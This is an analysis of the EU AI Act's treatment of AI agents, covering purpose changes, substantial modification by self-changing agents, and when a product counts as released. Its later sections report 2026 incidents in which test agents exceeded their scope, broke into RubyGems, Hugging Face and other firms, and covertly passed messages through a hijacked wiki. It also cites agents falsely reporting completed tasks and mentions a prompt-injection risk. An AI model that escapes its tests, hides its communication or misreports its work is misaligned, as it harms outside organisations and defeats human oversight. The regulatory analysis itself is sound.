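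Schnurr shows that it can be hard to tell when a company has changed a system's intended purpose. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system, using a prepared prompt to produce a ranked shortlist, has clearly changed the purpose, even though the system itself is the same. In a second case, the company gives all its staff a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they have the assistant summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare skills and degrees systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's risk-based approach.

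Under the European Commission's draft, the summaries in his example would probably fall outside the high-risk category if they only restate facts, while comparisons that affect who reaches the shortlist would fall inside it. The draft does not settle whether an employee who makes a single such comparison has changed the product's purpose for the whole company. The Commission has left the details of Article 25(1) to its separate guidelines on the supply chain.

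A reasonable test is whether the firm has adopted the use as its own. Under that test, a single experiment by one employee would be misuse, while a recruiting tool with a fixed prompt or a routine that managers know about and rely on would be a modification. In the hiring example, the firm's manager assigned the vacancy to the agent and hired from its list, which is more than an experiment. If she lets the agent reuse its saved script for the next vacancy, it becomes very hard to argue that nothing has changed.

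### Purposes that nobody chose

All these readings depend on a person having decided on the use. Schnurr also describes a general-purpose system whose provider adds planning and tool use. The system may begin to do things that serve a high-risk purpose once it is connected to a company's internal systems, even though nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the AI Office to clarify how the vendor and the company should share responsibility.

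Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in whether vendors or their customers become providers, and it is one of the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. However, Schnurr does not propose to spare the vendor, and his objection follows from the text. Article 25(1)(c) applies only when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party modifies the purpose. An agent is none of these, so the provision does not apply when an agent changes direction on its own.

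Timing is also a problem. A provider has to complete the conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service. If a purpose emerges halfway through a task, the system is already in service, so it is too late to meet that deadline for the new purpose.

### Whether the goal contains the purpose

One reply is that an agent's purpose always comes from the goal a person gave it. This works well for the warehouse vacancy. Filling a vacancy requires choosing among applicants, and the European Commission defines recruitment as the whole process from finding potential applicants to concluding the contract. The manager left the method to the agent, but the task she gave it was recruitment. She may not have intended a scoring script, but point 4(a) concerns selecting people, with or without one. On these facts, Schnurr's gap does not arise, and Article 25(1)(c) can apply to the firm unless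 paragraph 12 already makes the vendor responsible.

The reply fails when a goal can be reached without any high-risk use. Suppose the manager tells the agent to reduce overtime in the warehouse. The agent could rearrange shifts around the hours workers say they are available, which the Commission's draft places outside Annex III. Or it could use the warehouse scanners to rate each worker's speed and give the slowest fewer shifts. That would evaluate performance and allocate work based on individual behaviour, and point 4(b) lists both. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the manager may not learn which method the agent chose until a worker complains.

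One could still hold the firm responsible because whoever lets an agent choose its methods accepts the methods it chooses. That is a good argument for treating the firm as the deployer, since deployers answer for how they use a system, but a weaker one for treating it as the provider. Someone who delegates a task does not decide to change what the product is for, and the firm lacks the knowledge of the product that a provider's duties require. If delegation were enough, any company that used a general agent would risk becoming its provider each time it set an open-ended goal.

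### Whether the vendor must block the use

The other reply places the burden on the vendor, which writes the scaffold and can make the agent stop before it starts judging people. The European Commission's draft gives this some support. Under the draft, Annex III's entry for systems intended to influence elections does not cover general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against such use. Its example is a chatbot that clearly says it cannot give voting advice. Here the system's behaviour is evidence of what its provider intended, whereas paragraph 12 mentions only documents.

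Under the draft's reasoning, an office agent that refuses to score job applicants would not be intended for scoring them. The draft does not draw this conclusion for employment, and it would be useful if the final version did. Schnurr points out a similar gap in Article 25(2), which leaves unclear whether a provider that forbids high-risk changes in writing must also back the ban with technical safeguards.

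A general refusal to rank anything connected with jobs would be too broad. The Commission places tools that help candidates tailor a CV or find the most suitable vacancies outside point 4(a), so an agent would have to rank vacancies for a job seeker but decline to rank job seekers for an employer. It can usually distinguish the two from context. This is harder when the instruction doesn't describe the task as ranking people, such as when a subagent is told to "sort the spreadsheet" and each row represents a person.

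Asking would often be better than refusing. The office agent could tell the manager that it is about to rank the applicants, that the vendor has not approved it for this, and that the firm may become legally responsible for the result. If she tells it to go ahead, a human has made the decision, and Article 25(1)(c) fits easily. If she declines, the agent can put the applications in order of arrival and leave the judging to her. Asking would also work for the warehouse shifts, where the instruction alone did not contain the purpose.

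No provision requires the vendor of an ordinary agent to build in such a question. Paragraph 12 gives the vendor an incentive to do so, because a vendor without consistent limits may have sold a high-risk system. But the incentive disappears if written exclusions alone are enough to avoid that classification, since they cost the vendor much less than a safeguard that interrupts its customers.

Safeguards also fail. Suppose the vendor has excluded the assessment of applicants in all its documents and built in the question, but the agent does not recognise that it is assessing applicants and ranks the 120 anyway. The vendor did not intend this use, and the manager did not choose the method. If a court also held that her goal did not include this purpose, the agent would be an ordinary system when it made the selection. The firm could still become the provider later if it found the script and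 kept using it. That would protect applicants for the next vacancy, but not the 110 the agent had already passed over.

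## When a self-changing agent becomes a new system

An agent covered by the high-risk rules needs a conformity assessment before release and another after any "substantial modification". Suppose the vendor in the hiring example starts selling a recruitment edition of its office agent in 2028. It tests the agent, documents the results and completes the assessment, and the logistics firm buys a copy. Over the next year, the vendor replaces the language model, while the agent stores notes on what the operations manager likes and writes several tools for its own use. At some point, the assessment may no longer describe the agent the firm is using.

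### The two triggers in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system after its release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. It must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change that the provider foresaw in that assessment is therefore never a substantial modification, however large it is.

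The preamble sets a lower bar. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, makes the system a new one. A recital cannot override an article, so a provider can argue that compliance must actually be affected. But the examples suggest that legislators also had ordinary technical changes in mind.

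Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the vendor never sells the modified version and the current customer keeps using it. If a customer or other third party makes the modification and the system stays high-risk, that party becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b).

Unlike Article 25(1)(c) on changes of purpose, Article 3(23) does not require a person to make the change, so an agent can substantially modify itself. The vendor then stays the provider and probably has to carry out the new assessment, perhaps because of a file on a customer's server that the vendor has never seen.

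### A concept from product law

The term comes from general EU product law. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, explains it. Nannini and colleagues list the guide's three conditions for software: the update must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate; it must change the hazard or raise the risk; and someone must then make the updated product available or put it into service. Fitting a forklift with a cage for lifting people would meet these conditions, while replacing a worn tyre is maintenance. Schnurr adds that under the guide a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect, so a second assessment can be much smaller than the first.

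Nannini and colleagues see this as the "deepest structural tension" in the current framework. They argue that the Blue Guide's conditions suit separate software updates, whereas an agent's behaviour shifts continuously and the same copy keeps running without anyone releasing it again. Article 43(4) deals with the lack of a new release, since it expressly covers a system that the current deployer keeps using. Continuous change is harder to address because Article 3(23) refers to "a change", and if an agent has saved 400 notes, perhaps no single note altered anything that an authority could measure.

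The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, uses almost the same definition. Schnurr recommends borrowing the method in the Commission's draft guidance on that law, which is to check whether an update enables new attacks or makes known risks more likely or more serious. The Commission announced guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, but it has yet to issue its promised guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act, so the answers below rest on the AI Act's wording and on commentary.

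### Six ways an assessed agent can change

The table applies Article 3(23) to the recruitment edition.

| Change | Probably not substantial if | Probably substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | The vendor planned for new models, and this one passes the tests in its plan | The vendor had no such plan, and accuracy or bias changes |
| New tool | It comes from a list that the vendor assessed | It adds new data about applicants or a new way to attack the agent |
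| Tool the agent wrote | It stays within limits that the vendor tested | It judges people by criteria that the vendor never tested |
| Accumulated memory | The notes concern matters such as layout or office hours | The notes change who reaches the shortlist |
| Revised standing instructions | The ranking stays the same | They add a criterion or remove a safeguard |
| Wider permissions | The vendor assessed the agent with those permissions | They remove a human check on which the assessment relied |

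Model makers often replace their models, so vendors should expect model swaps more than any other change. In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor swaps the model inside an assessed hiring system for a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. He leaves the result open because it depends on what the assessment anticipated. If the assessment included no plan for such swaps, the change could hardly fall outside Article 3(23), since the model makes all the agent's judgments. The model maker might also update its model under the same name, which would change the vendor's system without any action by the vendor. Vendors of high-risk agents therefore have good reason to demand fixed model versions in their contracts.

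Suppose the agent gets a new tool for opening web pages that applicants link to. An applicant could hide an instruction in one of those pages for the agent to rank them first. The agent might score as well as before on the vendor's test applications but no longer meet the Act's security requirements.

The customer can change the agent too. In another of Schnurr's examples, an HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's interface. The vendor foresaw this use but assessed only the settings within the range it tested. Standing instructions can also change the agent, and their length does not indicate their effect. "Write in a friendlier tone" does not change the ranking, but "prefer people without career breaks" adds a new criterion. If that criterion is a substantial modification, the logistics firm becomes the provider because it made the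 change. An instruction for a single vacancy is more like input than a change to the system, although a firm that repeats it for every vacancy has in effect made it permanent.

Wider permissions mostly affect human oversight. Suppose the vendor assessed an agent that proposes a shortlist and waits for the manager's approval, and the firm turns off the approval step. If the vendor's assessment also covered the agent without that step, turning it off has no legal effect. If the manual forbids turning it off, the firm breaches its duty to follow the instructions. The firm has arguably also modified the system, because the vendor demonstrated human oversight on the assumption that a person would approve each list.

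Changes through memory are the hardest to judge because nobody decides to make them. Suppose the manager passes over several candidates who want part-time work. The agent notes that she prefers full-time staff and stops shortlisting part-time applicants, many of whom are parents. Each note accurately records what she did, but together the notes act as a criterion that the vendor never tested and that may be discriminatory. The vendor would discover this only by running its tests with the firm's notes loaded.

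An agent's results can also change when the agent itself does not. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. Nobody has validated the ward system on the new ratings, and it may miss deteriorating patients. A recruitment agent would have the same problem if a job board began to shorten applications. Article 3(23) does not cover these cases because nobody has changed the ward system or the recruitment agent. Their providers have to detect the problem through monitoring after sale.

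### Agents that write their own tools

Live-SWE-agent writes its own tools, and Claude Code can replace a built-in procedure with one it worked out itself. This does not make either of them high-risk, but a vendor could build a recruitment agent that changes itself in the same way.

Such a vendor would foresee that its agent writes tools, since it told the agent to, but not that the agent would write a script that deducts points for employment gaps. Whether the change is substantial therefore depends on whether the vendor has to foresee the kind of tool or the particular tool. Nannini and colleagues count choosing from a documented list of tools as normal operation, and place novel patterns of tool use that the provider did not anticipate among the hardest cases. On their approach, permission to write tools does not by itself make using the script normal operation.

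What the tool does matters more than who wrote it. A program that opens an unusual file format gives the agent the same application it would otherwise have received in another format, so no applicant's chances depend on it. But a scoring script decides who gets an interview. Claude Code's replacement procedure suggests a further case, in which a recruitment agent replaces the vendor's procedure for checking its rankings with one it has written. The vendor's evidence would then concern a check that no longer takes place, so the change would be a substantial modification unless the vendor had also assessed the replacement mechanism.

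It also matters whether the agent keeps the tool. If it writes a script, uses it once and deletes it, the script is closer to one of the agent's outputs than to a part of the system. Applicants lose little protection as a result, because the Act's accuracy requirements also cover outputs and the vendor should have tested what kinds of scripts its agent writes. Once the agent saves the script for the next vacancy, as in the hiring example, the script becomes part of the system the firm uses.

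### How much a provider can assess in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Nannini and colleagues use "continuous learning" to mean changes to the model's parameters or decision boundaries. Recital 128 describes learning more broadly, as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which also fits an agent that works from its own notes and tools.

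The exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) covers changes the vendor determined in advance. An authority could reasonably conclude that foreseeing a change is not enough for these systems. A vendor can foresee that its agent will write scoring scripts without having determined any of them in advance. It could argue that foreseeing a change is always enough under Article 3(23) and that Article 43(4) only adds protection, but the exception would then be pointless, because every predetermined change is also foreseen.

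An advance assessment can cover a self-changing agent's later changes only if the vendor's evidence would still hold after them. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the high-risk requirements. A vendor therefore could not cover every change by writing that the agent "may create any tool and learn from any feedback". Every later change would then be foreseen, but listing possible changes does not demonstrate whether the agent would fulfil the requirements after them.

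Forklift manufacturers state a maximum weight and distance from the mast and show that the truck stays upright within those limits, instead of testing every attachment that a customer might fit. The vendor could likewise let its agent write only scripts that use facts about applicants from an approved list. The scaffold would run each new script on, say, 2,000 past applications and block it if accuracy fell too far or if it shortlisted men and women at clearly different rates. The vendor would then assess this filter instead of each script. If employment gaps were not on the list, the filter would have stopped the script in the hiring example before it ranked anyone.

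A filter's reliability depends on its test applications. A rule that favours people who live near the warehouse might be harmless in the towns where the vendor collected its data but exclude most of a minority community elsewhere. The vendor would have to limit where the agent is used as well as the scripts, or test the agent separately for each customer.

Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start and leaves the provider responsible for whatever the agent does within its limits. A narrow one is cheaper, and customers who go beyond it may become providers themselves. Under Article 43(2), providers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body reviews that choice before release. An authority might not see the limits until an applicant complains.

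### Behaviour that drifts without a trace

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently go on the EU market. A provider has to show that the agent keeps adequate logs, allows human oversight, is accurate and robust, and will remain under monitoring after sale. If the provider cannot detect when the agent's behaviour departs from what the provider assessed, it cannot show any of this for the agent that customers use.

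They describe this as the present legal position because, when they wrote in April 2026, they regarded the requirements as already binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed them to December 2027, so for now the requirements do not keep a recruitment agent off the market.

The reasoning is sound for the later date, but it depends mostly on the word "untraceable". A system that nobody can trace will fail traceability requirements almost by definition. How many agents the argument excludes depends on how hard tracing is. A vendor can usually establish what an agent did, because the scaffold runs every tool call and can record it. It is harder to establish that the agent's behaviour has changed, because the same agent may rank the same applicants differently on two occasions without having changed.

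Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save versions of the agent's tools, memory and permission rules at set intervals to separate drift from that normal variation. Providers would compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, start a reassessment when it moves past a threshold, and follow a written procedure for deciding whether the change is substantial. The law firm Bristows gives similar advice and notes that planned adaptation, continued learning and unplanned drift can look identical from outside. It also doubts that a record of the agent's stated reasoning is enough, since that reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

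The agent's own reports are no better as evidence. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues of deployed agents with email, persistent memory and command-line access. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not, and one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. An agent's behavior could therefore drift through ordinary messages from other agents, without its vendor or user changing anything.

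In principle, a vendor could establish a baseline by running the same 2,000 applications through the agent ten times at release to measure its normal variation, then repeat the test every month with each customer's saved notes and tools. But a vendor with 500 customers would have 500 agents that had each developed differently, and some customers would refuse to hand over notes on their applicants. The vendor could avoid collecting the notes by building the test into the product and receiving only the scores. It would still need good measures, and Nannini and colleagues report that no mature methods exist for evaluating drift where several agents work together. They cite research by Rath in which such systems degraded measurably but not at a steady rate, so good scores for a few months would not guarantee good scores the next month.

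A simpler way to respond to the argument is to limit the agent's drift. A recruitment agent that starts each vacancy with the same memory and tools cannot develop over a year, and its vendor needs to do far less monitoring. The agent would not learn how the firm works, but that may be acceptable for a product that decides who gets a job interview.

### Ten small updates

Even traceable changes can add up unnoticed. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. But he also suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates together amounts to a substantial modification.

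Suppose the vendor's assessment shows that the recruitment agent agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 90% of applicants. The vendor treats a drop of more than two percentage points as substantial, then releases ten updates that each lower agreement by half a point.

| Updates released | Agreement with the panel | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
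| 0 | 90.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 88.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 85.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

If the vendor compares each update only with the version before it, it never finds a substantial modification, even though after ten updates the agent would disagree with the panel about 180 of 1,200 applicants a year instead of 120. Measured against the original assessment, the agent crosses the threshold at the fifth update. With one update a month, a vendor that checked every three months would find this after the sixth update, when agreement with the panel had fallen by three points, while one that checked yearly would find it only after all ten.

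The Act arguably already requires comparison with the original assessment, because Article 3(23) refers to the "initial" assessment. The vendor could answer that the definition concerns "a change", and that no single one of its ten changes affected compliance. Periodic reassessment would settle this without requiring a new conformity assessment after every update.

The interval between reassessments is hard to set for agents that change themselves. A vendor decides when to release an update, but an agent might save twenty notes in a day, and a yearly check could come months after a change has caused harm. Scheduled reassessment would therefore work better as a backstop to the automatic monitoring that Nannini and colleagues propose. The checks would have to measure performance for each demographic group as well as overall. Schnurr notes that routine retraining can shift performance between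 groups, and an agent could still score 90% overall while becoming worse for older applicants.

Schnurr concedes that the compliance burden would count against his proposal, and the Commission has not adopted it. The guidance on monitoring after sale would be a suitable place for it. The amended Article 72 requires the Commission to adopt that guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment systems begin.

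### Agents that nobody assessed

All these comparisons start from a conformity assessment, but the vendor of the general office agent in the original hiring example never regarded it as high-risk and never carried one out. There are therefore no foreseen changes to distinguish from unforeseen ones, and no assessed purpose. Article 25(1)(b) also applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If the vendor replaces the model, adds tools and lets the agent act without approval, those changes are not a substantial modification.

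Schnurr concludes that the framework does not fit general-purpose systems in the same way and asks the AI Office for guidance. Such a system comes under the high-risk rules through a change of intended purpose, but an agent can become far more capable while its stated purpose stays the same. A vendor that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks also has no conformity assessment, only its own documented reasons for the exemption, which an authority can dispute.

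Bristows suggests recording a high-risk agent's tools, permissions, memory and behaviour at the time of assessment. The vendor of an agent that is not high-risk could make the same record at release, as a baseline. If a customer later used the agent for recruitment, both companies could at least tell what had changed since the sale. No rule requires such a record, and a vendor may prefer not to have one because an authority could use it against the vendor.

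The same problem affects systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. Outside the public sector, these systems come under the rules only after "significant changes in their designs". Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but an older system may have no conformity assessment to compare it with. The natural substitute is the system's design on the day the rules began to apply. A vendor that adds the ability to write tools in 2028 changes that design, but an agent that could already write tools does not change it by producing another scoring script. An older agent could therefore rewrite much of how it judges applicants and stay outside the high-risk rules, as long as its vendor did not change the design.

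## Placing on the market, and agents that act before release

Most duties in the AI Act depend on a product's release. A company becomes a provider by releasing a system, and it must finish the conformity assessment beforehand. A change counts as a substantial modification only after release. In the hiring example, the vendor released its office agent when it sold the first licence in the EU, so the moment is easy to find. But an agent can affect outsiders before anyone sells it. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and officials and lawyers disagree about whether the Act already applied to them.

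### Three terms for release

Under Article 3(9), "placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose.

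The vendor in the hiring example placed its agent on the market. A software shop that resells the agent makes it available but does not place it on the market again. If the logistics firm's programmer builds an agent for the office, the firm does not place the agent on the market, but puts it into service when the operations manager starts using it.

Under Article 3(11), only systems can be put into service, so the rules on models can apply to a model that a company uses purely in-house only if that use counts as placing it on the market. A provider's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if it takes place in the EU, so an agent that a Californian laboratory runs for itself in California has not been put into service.

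The definitions also depend on somebody supplying the product or deciding to use it. An agent that leaves its test environment looks much like a prototype forklift that rolls through the factory gate and knocks down a neighbour's wall. The manufacturer may be liable for the damage, but it has not placed the forklift on the market.

### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their release, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that collects AI laws. Companies must still comply with other EU law during this work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

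Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that such testing does not count as a release if it follows either Article 60 or the rules for regulatory sandboxes, which are test schemes supervised by an authority. Article 60 requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the national authority and the informed consent of the people involved. The vendor of a recruitment agent could therefore try it on real applicants before the conformity assessment, but only if the applicants agreed.

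Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also refers to an Article 60a for high-risk systems in certain products, such as vehicles and aircraft. Schnurr finds no such route for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. A company that tests one of these outside its own premises is therefore either exempt or subject to every duty that follows release. The difference between these outcomes is small for an ordinary office agent but large for the most capable models.

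Schnurr describes three common kinds of outside testing and leaves open whether each one counts as a release. The definitions give reasons both ways.

| Practice | Reason to call it testing | Reason to call it a release |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an unreleased model on a public website where visitors compare models | Visitors come to rate answers, and the developer wants the ratings | Anyone in the EU can use the model, and free supply counts |
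| Sending a random share of customers to a new version (an A/B test) | The developer is comparing two versions for a limited time | The customers use the results in their work |
| Giving selected companies a private preview | The developer wants feedback before the commercial launch | A company has received the product for use, and one recipient is enough |

A private preview is the closest to a release. The definition of "making available" does not require a supplier to offer the product to everyone, and a company that lets a preview agent handle its invoices is using it like any other software. If previews were always exempt, a vendor could avoid its duties by keeping a product in preview for years. But Schnurr also warns that treating every outside test as a release would heavily burden an industry that constantly updates its products.

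Under Recital 25, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers AI systems used for research unless they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A drug company that buys a general agent to plan its experiments is therefore an ordinary deployer.

### Models used only inside a company

Recital 97 deals with companies that use their own general-purpose model internally. In Schnurr's summary, the obligations for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons, provided the model does not pose systemic risk.

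Schnurr points out that a model used in the back office can gradually come to support a service for customers without the company supplying it to anyone. Agents make this more likely. Suppose an AI company lets an unreleased model run agents that fix faults in its public chatbot. In the first month engineers could easily do without them, but after a year nobody at the company may know how parts of the chatbot work. The agents would then have become essential to the service, with no clear date when that happened.

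The condition on systemic risk affects the largest laboratories most, because their strongest internal models are likely to exceed the threshold. On a broad reading, the recital subjects such a model to the Act even if the company never sells it. But a recital cannot add to an article, and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. On a narrower reading, the recital only denies these models an exception, and the requirement of market placement still applies. California's law on frontier models, by contrast, expressly mentions internal use.

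The Commission has moved towards the broad reading without adopting it. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

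### The incidents of 2026

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software components. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that independent researchers revealed in September that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked the registry. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received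 no formal report.

In the same spring, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, which they used to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, but Regnier speaks for the Commission, which received the report.

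The most serious case came in July, when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an AI agent that had compromised its infrastructure. The company replaced the affected credentials and went to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, were responsible. OpenAI said it had reduced their usual refusals to measure their hacking skills. Sol had already been released to the public, and the two models broke out to cheat on the test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

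Anthropic then disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that both companies informed EU officials. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the model had treated the access as part of the exercise.

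The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, had a similar problem. It began a routine test of hacking skills on 25 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that some agents had gone beyond the test's scope. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The test ran on controlled networks that imitate real ones. The agents had to break into three linked simulated environments and bring back a "flag", a token that proves success. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone.

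### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so on this view the duties begin months before anyone could buy the model. The Commission bases this on its 2025 guidelines for model providers. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding but set out the interpretation the Commission will use in enforcement.

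There is a good argument that the duty to test begins before release. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them for dangerous abilities, and recital 114 expects them to do so especially before the first release. A duty that began only on the day of release would come too late to require that earlier testing.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers reach while a company is still testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation built on concepts such as placing on the market, so using the powers before release raises "complex interpretive questions". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duty to report serious incidents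 in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market.

Both sides can be right about different models. The Commission's reading works for a model that its maker later releases, because the duties can then extend back over its development. It works poorly for a model that never leaves the laboratory, because nobody is the provider of that model under Article 3(3). The Next Web reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that the company never released.

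Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release, so the Act can still apply to the Hugging Face incident if the other model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the EU market. The Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, there might have been no duty to report the same damage at Hugging Face.

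The definition of a model's lifecycle may narrow this gap. The European Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A laboratory that trains a released model further and tests the result in-house is therefore arguably testing a model that is already on the market. Whether the Act covers an escaped agent would then depend on whether its model had its own pre-training run, which outsiders usually cannot tell.

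Another argument relies on the rule that real-world testing is not exempt, since an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. However, Article 3(57) describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these escapes.

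Even if the exemption ends when the agent gets out, there must be a separate ground for applying the Act, such as a release. Losing an exemption does not place a model on the market. Lagodinsky told MLex that legislators would have to update the Act if it could not cover a technology able to break out of its tests. He locates the risk in a model's "technological availability" rather than its release to the public. That describes the danger better than the present definitions do, but adopting it would require changing the law.

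### What companies have to report

Article 55 requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The Next Web reports that signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

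None of these deadlines clearly fits the German wiki. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so The Next Web finds that no deadline obviously applies when a model merely behaves in a way nobody intended. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. Its account of RubyGems suggests the same, because agents that only did harmless tasks would have caused nothing to report. But a registry that has to turn away new users for four days has suffered some harm, whatever the agents were trying to do.

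The rules also depend on the provider noticing first. The European Commission has opened other channels. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes one of them, a complaint tool for the public. The tool could help someone like the operator of a small website, who may see odd behaviour long before the laboratory does but will rarely know whose agent it is.

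Küsters compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and scheduled flights. He asks the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, whether in the Code of Practice, in guidance or through a separate mechanism. A reporting duty need not depend on placing on the market. But if the duty appears only in a voluntary code, a company could sign the code and still argue that the Act required nothing of it before release.

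### What the AI Office can order

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to ask providers of general-purpose models to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports from the news agency AFP. Four days earlier Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, had told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models and that its powers go no further than "the ability to impose fines".

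Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission *request* a restriction, withdrawal or recall, so the power Scannell denies does exist. He is closer to the truth about how it works in practice, because the penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Scannell adds that a restriction may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet.

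Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can examine models itself, make companies reduce the risks and, as a last resort, restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He thinks the office lacks political backing, staff and expertise. Benifei concedes part of Gori's point, since the strongest measures he lists concern models already on the market, and a model that no customer has cannot be recalled.

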